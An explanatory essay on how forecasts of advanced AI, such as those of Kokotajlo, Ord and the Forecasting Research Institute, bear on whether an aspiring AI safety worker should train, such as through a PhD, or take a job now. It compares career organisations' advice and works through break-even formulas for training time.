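# Career and training choices in AI safety when forecasts of advanced AI conflict

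## What is the choice, and how far apart are the forecasts?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, which could happen if people lose control of them or if someone uses them to seize power or build weapons. The field includes technical research, work in governments and think tanks, and a good deal of ordinary hiring and management. People who want to join it have to decide how long to train first. The answer depends partly on how soon the dangerous systems will arrive, and well-informed forecasters differ on that by decades.

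A computer science graduate in December 2026 might have to choose between an offer of a PhD place for autumn 2027 and a possible junior job at a small safety organisation in the new year. A PhD takes three to seven years, so she would finish between 2030 and 2034. She would be a student during the decisive years if AI transformed the world in 2029, but would have more than a decade to use what she learned if that happened in 2045.

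People in the field call the job direct work, meaning work that itself aims to reduce AI risk. The PhD would mostly build career capital, which is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective. The two overlap, since a PhD student can publish safety research and a first job teaches a lot. The job would make her a research contributor, who carries out studies that others have designed. People usually do a PhD to become a research lead, who designs and directs studies.

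Among the other routes, a master's degree takes one or two years. A fellowship is a funded placement that combines mentoring with research or policy work. Most fellowships last months, though a few last two years. Reaching a position of influence in government takes about ten years, the figure Benjamin Todd used in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded.

Forecast dates are only one input to her choice, and personal fit or leverage could outweigh them. Personal fit is how well she would do in a role compared with her other options. Leverage is how much difference a unit of her work makes, given when the big changes come. Training also has a break-even boost, which is how much more effective it must make her to compensate for the work she gave up. If she guesses that AI will leave her ten useful years and she spends five of them training, she would have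 to become twice as effective to break even.

### Until what?

In AI safety, a person's "timelines" are their forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Short timelines mean within about five years, long timelines mean ten years or more, and medium timelines fall in between. People often describe their timelines without saying which milestone they mean, which causes a lot of confusion.

One common milestone is automated AI research, the point at which AI systems can carry out AI research and development without people. Forecasters watch it because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, though almost everyone defines it a little differently. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*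 (2026), gives as examples AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord picks that threshold because most career plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

The forecasts in the table below all date from 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published one in *Import AI 455* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, posted figures that Trevor Levin quotes in an essay for the newsletter Multiplier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes whole probability curves, and Ord's essay reproduces one from early in the year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the latest view from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied a week later in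 *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The panel figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
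| Greenblatt, in Multiplier | Spring | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
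| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | A commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
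| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz | November | An AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The forecasters use benchmark trends, revenue figures and models of how research speeds up, but each ultimately relies on judgement to pick numbers that seem right. Greenblatt, commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave nearly the same figures as in the table but said "my views aren't that stable on reflection".

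Clark's 2028 and the panel's 2050 are 22 years apart, but much of that gap exists because they forecast different milestones. Clark is forecasting a system that can build the next system. The panel's definition requires an AI to do at least 90% of the useful work in every desk occupation better than a strong professional, at no more than five times what the person costs. Automated AI research could come years before that. Clark qualified the forecast too, and did not expect the milestone in 2026, thought a first demonstration might involve a model well behind the best, and wrote that it was unclear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI could automate.

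However, the different milestones can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve and the panel's forecast. Kokotajlo's milestone, matching top experts, is a higher bar than the panel's, beating the 90th percentile, yet his median is twenty years earlier. Some features of the panel's question do push its answers later. It has a cost ceiling, and panellists were forecasting the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year AGI arrives. But these features seem unlikely to account for twenty years.

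The panel's forecast is also later than its headline date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and the chance by 2039 from 25% to about 20%. These adjusted figures are rough because they combine medians across many people.

Much of the dispute is over what happens after AI research is automated. Mowshowitz expects AI that can do the rest of white-collar work to follow quickly, because the automated researchers would build it. People with long timelines usually deny this. Karthik Tadepalli gives their reasoning in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), arguing that progress outside AI research may need data from other fields, which faster AI research won't supply. The futurist Ramez Naam also argues the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence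 explosion"?* (2026). Someone who thinks the step after automated AI research is slow could accept both Clark's date and the panel's.

The forecasts also assume different conditions. In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project explained that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Governments or companies may slow progress down, so a person planning a career should push those dates back further the more likely she thinks a slowdown is.

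### Why a single year misleads

Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve peaked at 2028, making that the most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. Both are possible because the curve is lopsided. It rises fast, since the milestone can't arrive in the past, and then falls slowly over decades, so the many later years together hold far more probability than the peak year.

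Kokotajlo's median was 2030, meaning he thought arrival by that year was as likely as not. His 80% interval ran from 2027, the year by which he gave arrival a 10% chance, to some time after 2050, when the chance reached 90%. That range is so wide that "short timelines" describes his view poorly, and "four years" describes it even less well.

Ord also splits Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. If the graduate takes five years over her PhD, she will finish in the autumn of 2032, a few months before the next term ends. Kokotajlo's curve therefore gives about a 60% chance that the milestone arrives before she has her doctorate. Ord's own curve has the same shape but is more stretched out, and he puts about a one-in-five chance on transformative AI within five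 years. She would lose most of the information in these forecasts by rounding either probability to a yes or no.

Ord's essay, published by Forethought, mainly argues for holding a broad distribution. Ord says informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them hold broad distributions themselves. (Ord also thinks the field undervalues projects that take five years or more to produce results.) The argument against a narrow range seems right. It is less obvious how much weight to give each expert when combining their forecasts, and the events of November 2026 made that harder to decide.

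### The November revisions

Kokotajlo has since revised that curve. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for a similar milestone, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. It later moved towards 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the whole history back to 2018. In April 2026, the group's medians for AI that beats experts moved earlier by about a year and a half because coding agents had improved faster than it expected, and in August the medians barely changed.

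Then METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team used internal performance and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

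Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several simple extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, and they moved their forecasts into 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

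Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of that computing power when they become more productive. Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls that some commentators used to support the estimate, in which employees reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

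The point about computing power looks like the stronger of the two, but METR's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle. The November evidence is a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner. It has much less bearing on the panel's broader milestone, because METR did not study the step from one to the other. The best-known forecasters in the field changed their forecasts by a year or more in one quarter, and anyone who chooses a PhD will see many more such revisions before graduating.

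### How past forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd informally graded 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and both underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

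Some of the misses were large. Todd, more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

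Forecasters appear to have done better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one bad miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The last two forecasts also underestimated progress, but the forecasts were not badly wrong overall.

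The record of missed forecasts isn't enough to conclude that the people saying 2050 are wrong again, partly because the misses weren't independent. Todd traces many of his own to a single question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasts about mathematics and coding were too low for the same reason, which makes those misses closer to one surprise than to half a dozen.

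The misses were also mostly about test scores and sales. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. The panel's milestone covers every desk occupation, so it has at least as much to do with the wider economy as with FrontierMath. The long-range dispute also depends on things that haven't happened yet, so a forecaster could have underestimated progress on every benchmark up to 2026 and still be right about 2050. In the 80,000 Hours interview, for example, Todd described a slow scenario in which more computing power becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

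Still, the errors are a reason to adjust the forecasts. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Experts who underestimated this year's progress by that much have probably also underestimated the chance of advanced AI within five years, even if the later dates in their range are reasonable.

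## What do career organisations advise?

80,000 Hours, the best-known organisation giving career advice in this field, has changed its position on AI forecasts more than once. Its *AI safety technical research career review* dates from a time when it expected AI to transform society "over the coming decades". Forecasts had little influence on individual advice then. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, the career adviser Alex Lawsen (2023) told readers not to pay much attention to median forecasts, because finding a path that suited them could easily matter more than choosing one to fit a forecast date.

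In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI and do little or no new research on careers outside AI. It had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but had also covered pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation explained that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It added that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. It wrote that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It also suggested that readers check whether their plans fitted their own best-guess timelines, which differs considerably from Lawsen's advice.

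The announcement drew objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good. One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work as a sister organisation and keep the general careers service, which had taken thirteen years to build. The commenter also argued that short timelines make specialists in nuclear war and pandemics more important, including those who don't believe the timelines, and that an AGI-focused adviser would struggle to reach them. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. The staff member also accepted that losing part of the old audience "might even reduce our impact on AI".

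This change matters little to people who have already decided to work on AI safety, but people still choosing between AI and another field, such as pandemic prevention, have lost an adviser that used to research both.

Some time after January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in the announcement to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, moved its forecasts to earlier dates in April and again in November.

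### The age rule and the 30% rule

80,000 Hours' primer *Why AGI could be here soon* advises that, all else equal, people under 24 should typically focus on building career capital and people over 30 should focus on using the skills they have. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. The main reason, which Todd gave in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, is that established people can't increase their career capital as much.

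The age cut-offs are judgement calls, and age is mostly a proxy for experience. The primer gives older people who need to reskill the same advice as beginners, and adds that a person's actual opportunities matter a lot.

For the graduate with two offers, the 80,000 Hours primer seems to favour a good job over the PhD, though the age rule could be read the other way. 80,000 Hours expects most beginners to need one to three years of skill-building, and its examples are finishing college, a master's in machine learning or an entry-level policy job. It also says that a job at a relevant organisation is often the best way to gain career capital, as well as the quickest way to help.

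The primer also advises people to plan for a period of four to 15 years when deciding how much to train. Its reasoning is that AGI might arrive in three to five years, but unusually good opportunities to help would probably continue for one to ten years afterwards, while AI was improving itself and companies were first deploying it. Over that period, a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive than they would otherwise have been is "probably a good deal".

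Suppose a person does one unit of useful work a year. If she spends a year training, she produces nothing that year but an extra 0.3 units in every later year. She then needs 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, years of work to make up the lost unit, so she breaks even about 4.3 years after starting the training, slightly more than the short end of the range. If she has only four years, including the training year, she produces 3.9 units instead of 4, a loss of 2.5%. If she has 15, she produces 18.2 instead of 15, a gain of 21%. On these assumptions, the training is worthwhile because she risks a very small loss for a fairly large gain.

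But the result depends heavily on people still being useful after AGI arrives. If their work stopped mattering then, the period would shrink to three to five years. The training year would then reduce her output by 13% in the short case and raise it by only 4% in the long one. 80,000 Hours argues for the longer period on the grounds that the most important moments probably come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future, and that by then each person may be directing hundreds of AI workers. That's plausible, but nobody has seen such a situation.

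The comparison with "whatever else you would have done" also matters because people learn on the job. If a year of training would make her 30% more productive but a year of work would make her 15% more productive anyway, training adds only 0.15 units a year and takes 6.7 years to break even. 80,000 Hours gives no measurements of how much a master's or a policy job adds, so she would have to guess both numbers.

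Finally, the primer recommends that everyone have a backup plan, or choose steps that leave them in a reasonable position if AGI comes late or never. It suggests that undecided people try AI work for five years, because they can probably return to their old path. Returning is easier for a programmer than for someone who leaves a promotion track.

### What other organisations say

Much of the other advice comes from asking employers. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described who they wanted to hire. Several said that, outside technical research, a course or fellowship could be enough preparation for someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. The leaders also wanted applicants to publish work that showed employers their abilities.

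MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, mostly about technical work. It found that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire people who need hardly any supervision. They trust a reference from a known colleague who has worked with the applicant more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications. For governance jobs, they want direct experience of government, because people can't learn how institutions work from reading alone.

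BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI risk, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they mainly wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Their experience could come from another field, and a few impressive projects could substitute for years of work.

Two other career organisations, Successif and Probably Good, took part in *AMA: Ask Career Advisors Anything* (2025), a week of questions and answers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Successif helps experienced professionals move into AI safety, and Probably Good gives career advice across many causes. An adviser from Probably Good told someone without formal qualifications to apply anyway, and to build skills, experience and connections in any sector that would take them on.

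The table gives the advice by career stage. MATS and BlueDot mostly reported what employers want, so some of the advice to applicants in their rows is inferred from that.

| Organisation | Student | Recent graduate | Mid-career professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Finish the degree, test different skills cheaply, and try for fellowships | Apply for entry-level jobs and fellowships; failing that, build a skill for 1–3 years | Spend 20–200 hours reading and meeting people, then apply |
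| MATS Research | Work with an established researcher who can vouch for you | For research, the same; for governance, get a placement in government | Apply with senior research or engineering experience |
| BlueDot Impact | Take a free course | Build a record through a few impressive projects | Bring a record from another field and take a course for context |
| Successif | Outside its main service | Check whether a non-profit job would build the right skills faster than a company job | Get to know people in the field first, then learn the subject in more depth |

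The organisations disagree most about how ready a newcomer has to be. 80,000 Hours told its newsletter readers that they don't need ten years of experience, while MATS described employers who want people able to set their own research agendas. This is partly because 80,000 Hours excluded technical research from its remark about courses and fellowships, while the MATS interviews were mainly about technical research. The graduate wants to do technical research, so the MATS findings are probably closer to what she'd face.

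The organisations also differ on where to begin. 80,000 Hours sends people to its job board early on, whereas BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* recommends starting from a problem you want to solve rather than from open jobs. BlueDot's approach suits people who might start their own project. It's less useful to someone who needs a salary soon, although BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field.

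Advice on credentials also differs. The Probably Good adviser in the *AMA* thought that hiring managers in effective altruism care less about them than most corporate employers do. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that degrees matter more for more competitive positions, though impressive papers can substitute for them. Both could be true, since research posts are among the most competitive.

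By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also appealing more strongly to older people. Experts it interviewed for *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reported a shortage of people who can manage staff and build organisations. The best candidates are often later in their careers and have less time for courses and networking, so 80,000 Hours encourages people who have scaled a non-profit or startup to apply for advising right away. This supports the over-30 half of the age rule, at least for people with management skills.

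### How good is the evidence?

The organisations base this advice on advising calls, what employers tell them, and their own judgement, not on controlled comparisons between people who trained and similar people who went straight to work.

Advisers gain a lot of experience from the calls. *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* reports that 80,000 Hours has helped more than 5,000 people. But that number doesn't include a failure rate, and advisers are more likely to hear back from people who got jobs. Even if every successful applicant had networked and published their work, that would be weak evidence that networking and publishing help, because many unsuccessful applicants may have done the same.

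Employers know what they look for, but MATS interviewed only a small group of them, which it chose using its own knowledge of the field. It describes its report as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. Job adverts at least show which roles employers were willing to pay for. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses adverts from March 2023 to March 2026. Its author started with adverts because the important knowledge about the field's needs tends to be unwritten or unpublished. The adverts all came from the 80,000 Hours job board, so they reflect that organisation's view of which jobs are worth listing.

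Several advisers also have a stake in what people decide. 80,000 Hours both advises people about the field and recruits for it, and its *Building the field of AI safety* lists the organisation's own career guidance as an example of field-building. In September 2026 it introduced an AI adviser that can, with a user's permission, pass their details to a database that 80,000 Hours' headhunters search on behalf of hiring managers. Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, report an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses. The rating request appears after the adviser's fourth message, so the ratings can't measure whether anyone's career improved. However, the team tests whether the adviser avoids empty encouragement when a user rightly thinks a job is out of reach.

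BlueDot likewise concluded from its interviews that newcomers should start with BlueDot's course. That recommendation has some outside support, as the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey mentioned BlueDot's courses more than any other programme. The MATS finding that employers can't take on enough juniors is more convincing, because MATS trains juniors and so has an interest in reporting that employers want more of them.

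These incentives mostly favour telling people to apply. An extra applicant is little burden to an employer and might turn out to be excellent, while most of the losses from failure fall on the applicant. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a forum essay from October 2025, argues that this is worst for mid-career professionals, who give up the most to switch. Another version of the essay, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, points out that advisers can honestly recommend gambles that mostly fail. A field might benefit from a hundred people trying for five jobs. But unless someone publishes how many try and how many succeed, nobody can tell whether the failure rate is healthy or wasteful, and applicants can't work out their odds.

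The few available figures suggest that AI safety jobs are hard to get. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should still complete one in 2026. The 80,000 Hours job board had a little over 300 AI safety roles in September 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because jobs turn over during the year and some fellows are already employed, but many trained people are clearly competing for each opening. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Karen Maria Alston described the persistence it takes "simply to reach the starting line". Todd, who thinks some people can enter the field within months, also told 80,000 Hours that many of the jobs are very competitive.

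This is a reason for a mid-career professional to apply before resigning. It is a weaker reason for the graduate to turn down a job, since she already has the offer.

The employer evidence is also less useful to anyone considering a long course of training, because it mostly covers whom organisations want to hire now. The graduate would finish a five-year PhD in 2032. *Policy career planning* points out that nearly all career advice assumes the world people trained for will still be there when they finish. MATS did ask its interviewees to look ahead, and they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. When a reader asked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report had been, the MATS Research team replied that it hadn't formally checked and suggested looking again in two years.

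## How much value does a delay of several years lose?

80,000 Hours based its 30% rule on calculations for someone who knows how many useful years she has left, either four or 15. A real person has only a forecast, which spreads the chance of advanced AI arriving over many years, so she has to average over all of them. A short formula can do this.

### The break-even formula

If she starts work now, her career has some expected value, which we can call 1. A share S of that value comes after the years she would otherwise spend training, and the remaining 1 − S comes during those years.

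She doesn't lose all of 1 − S by training, because trainees often do useful work. Let w be her useful output during training as a fraction of what the job would have produced. The training years then give her w(1 − S). The later years give her S, plus whatever boost b the training provides, which makes S(1 + b). She breaks even when the two parts add up to the 1 she would have had from working:

w(1 − S) + S(1 + b) = 1

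Rearranging this gives the break-even boost:

b = (1 − w)(1 − S) / S

The top of the fraction is the work she gives up, and the bottom is the later work in which she can make up for it. For example, if training takes five unproductive years out of ten useful ones, S is 0.5 and b is 1. As with the 30% rule, b includes only what training adds beyond what she would learn on the job.

The break-even boost rises faster and faster as S falls. With no useful work during training, it is 11% when S is 0.9 and 25% when S is 0.8, but 233% when S is 0.3 and 400% when S is 0.2. Disagreements about dates therefore change plans much less among people who expect AI to arrive late than among those who expect it early.

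### Lawsen's example

Lawsen did a simple version of this calculation in March 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, using a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The median date for AGI was July 2027. Users gave a 9% chance that an AI had already met the question's conditions, and a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, then about six years away.

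Excluding the 9%, the chance of finishing a six-year delay before AGI is 41/91, or 45%. If work after AGI is worthless, someone who delays a career by six years keeps 45% of its value. Training would have to make that person about 2.2 times as effective to compensate.

That figure assumes a trainee produces nothing, which Lawsen called badly wrong for PhD students. Lawsen thought a PhD was usually more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, although American students often spend the first year or two in classes. Two years of classes followed by four years at three-quarters of a full job's output would average half of a full job's output. At that average (w = 0.5), the student would need to become only 1.6 times as effective.

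A six-year delay that began when Lawsen wrote would end in early 2029, so it's too soon to say whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

Lawsen also warned against taking the Metaculus numbers literally, arguing that such forecasts are unreliable and that the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution. If most of the probability falls before training ends, flattening tends to move some of it later, which raises S and favours training. Flattening tends to lower S if most of the probability falls after training ends. Lawsen acknowledged that a flatter distribution might also put more weight on very early dates.

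### The same sum with 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The chance by January 2033, six years from now, can't be higher, so S is at least about 80%. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, S is 37%, ignoring the small chance it gave to 2026.

The table's 2033 figure for the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues starts from the middle of their range for AI that beats top experts, a 50% chance by the start of 2028. It then adds half of the remaining chance for the following five years, an assumption made only for illustration.

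| Forecast | Share of value kept after six years | Break-even effectiveness, no useful work in training | Break-even effectiveness, half a job's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2023 | 45% | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, in Forethought | 37% | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, extended | 25% | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | At least 80% | At most 1.25 times | At most 1.13 times |

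Under the panel's forecast, a fairly modest increase in the graduate's effectiveness could justify six years of training. Under the extended November forecast, she would have to become several times more effective to justify it, unless she did a lot of useful work as a student.

The choice of milestone also matters a great deal. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning AI that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using for coding. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that this would exist by April 2030. Anyone who treated this milestone as the end of her useful career would have to become more than ten times as effective to justify six unproductive years.

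His colleagues Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland had medians only 14 and 26 months later than his, but they didn't reach 90% until January 2050 and October 2070. People could probably still do useful safety work after AI had automated coding, though. Todd commented on Lawsen's post that what matters is the time until the danger arrives, however people define AGI.

### Counting the working years

Lawsen's calculation treats a career as producing a single benefit, which either comes in time or is lost. That assumption suits a book, which does no good until people can read it, but is less suited to a research career, because a researcher produces something every year.

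Suppose AGI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years. After a six-year delay, she would still have four years to work before it arrived, but she would have lost six of her ten working years. S would therefore be 40%, and she would need to become 2.5 times as effective.

With a spread-out forecast, the error can go the other way. Suppose the graduate would work for 40 years from January 2027 unless AI made her work obsolete first. A rough calculation, using straight lines between the known points on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, gives her an average of just under nine useful years, with a little under four of them in the first six years. S is then about 55%, well above the 37% in the table, and she would have to become about 1.8 times as effective to break even.

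S is higher because AI arrives very late in some cases, and those cases contain many working years. Kokotajlo gave only a 24% chance that AI arrives after January 2037, but those cases account for about 95% of her expected useful years after training. So if she believed his curve and still spent six years training, she would mostly be betting on AI arriving after that date. The calculation also treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, which is doubtful, because a year of her work may achieve more if AI arrives early.

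The same calculation with the panel's forecast gives an S of about 79%, almost the same as before. Most of the loss comes from the time spent training, since someone who spends six years of a 40-year career in training gives up 15% of her working years even if AGI never arrives.

Lawsen's other big simplification was to count work after AGI as worthless, which Lawsen thought very unlikely to be true. If work after AGI were worth half as much as work before it, the 2023 example would keep about 73% of the career's value, and the break-even figure would fall from 2.2 to 1.4. The 30% rule was also sensitive to this assumption.

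The sum also ignores the chance to change plans. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, so a student can drop out if forecasts shorten. But if her forecast shortens because AGI has just arrived, dropping out won't help. A person who took a job can still apply for a PhD if forecasts lengthen. Lawsen didn't know which effect was larger.

### Ord's case for slow projects

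Ord makes the best-known recent argument for long projects in his Forethought essay. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publishing deal, the writing, and a year or more for readers to respond. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on the risks of human extinction, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and he has since met many people who say the book inspired them to work on those risks. His example shows that such a project can work, but people who gave up on a book or finished one too late are less likely to tell their stories.

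Ord then guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Ord reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a fair amount of value and still be better.

That seems reasonable on Ord's own forecast. With his 2038 median, a ten-year project might keep 55% to 60% of its value. Other things equal, a project taking five to ten years would need to be only about 1.25 to 1.8 times as good as the best quick alternative. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, a five-year project keeps about 40% of its value and a ten-year one about 24%, so these projects would need to be about 2.5 to four times as good. Someone who accepts that curve should expect fewer long projects to beat the quick alternatives.

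In Wiblin's (2026) interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord conceded that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but said this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, since a good bet can still lose.

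Ord's argument is stronger for founders than for most students, because multiples of 10 or 100 are more plausible for an organisation or a new research field, which can grow as other people add to it. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined it. Ord also lists a PhD as a long-term option, but a PhD mostly improves one person's work, so it's much harder to see how it would make that person ten times as useful.

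### Work done now may count for more

Ord concedes that a long project has costs besides arriving too late. Few people work on AI safety and governance now, and more will probably do so later, so an extra person may make more difference today. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of AI arriving first.

Todd had made a similar objection to Lawsen's sum in 2023 and put numbers on it. Todd thought the AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger came. On that view, a year spent building the community is worth 10–20% more if it happens a year earlier, and a year's work now is worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. (Growth of 10–20% compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 times over a decade, so the top of that range needs growth of about 26%.)

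Todd also argued that some research has to happen in sequence. A hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

These effects can make long training unattractive even to someone with long timelines. If a year's work loses a tenth of its value for each year it is delayed, S on the panel's forecast falls from 79% to about half. The graduate would then have to become roughly twice as effective to justify six unproductive years, which is slightly more than the improvement needed under Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve without this adjustment.

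Lawsen replied that a PhD replaces the most junior years of a career, when people produce the least, rather than pushing the whole career back by several years. The calculations above assume equal output every year, so they overstate what a beginner gives up. Lawsen added that research leads may become more useful as the field grows, because new juniors need direction, and that people working shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. Todd accepted that work could become more valuable for reasons like these.

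The adjustment should probably be smaller for a PhD student than for someone putting off a job she could already do well. The result depends heavily on how quickly the value of each person's work falls, which nobody has measured.

### Should forecasts change how many people train?

Tristan Cook, in a comment on the post, agreed with Lawsen that personal fit is important but didn't think this meant that timelines hardly matter. Most forecasts had shortened in the previous few years, so Cook thought the ideal number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen too. A person would now need to be better suited to a PhD to justify doing one, which Cook described as raising the "personal fit bar".

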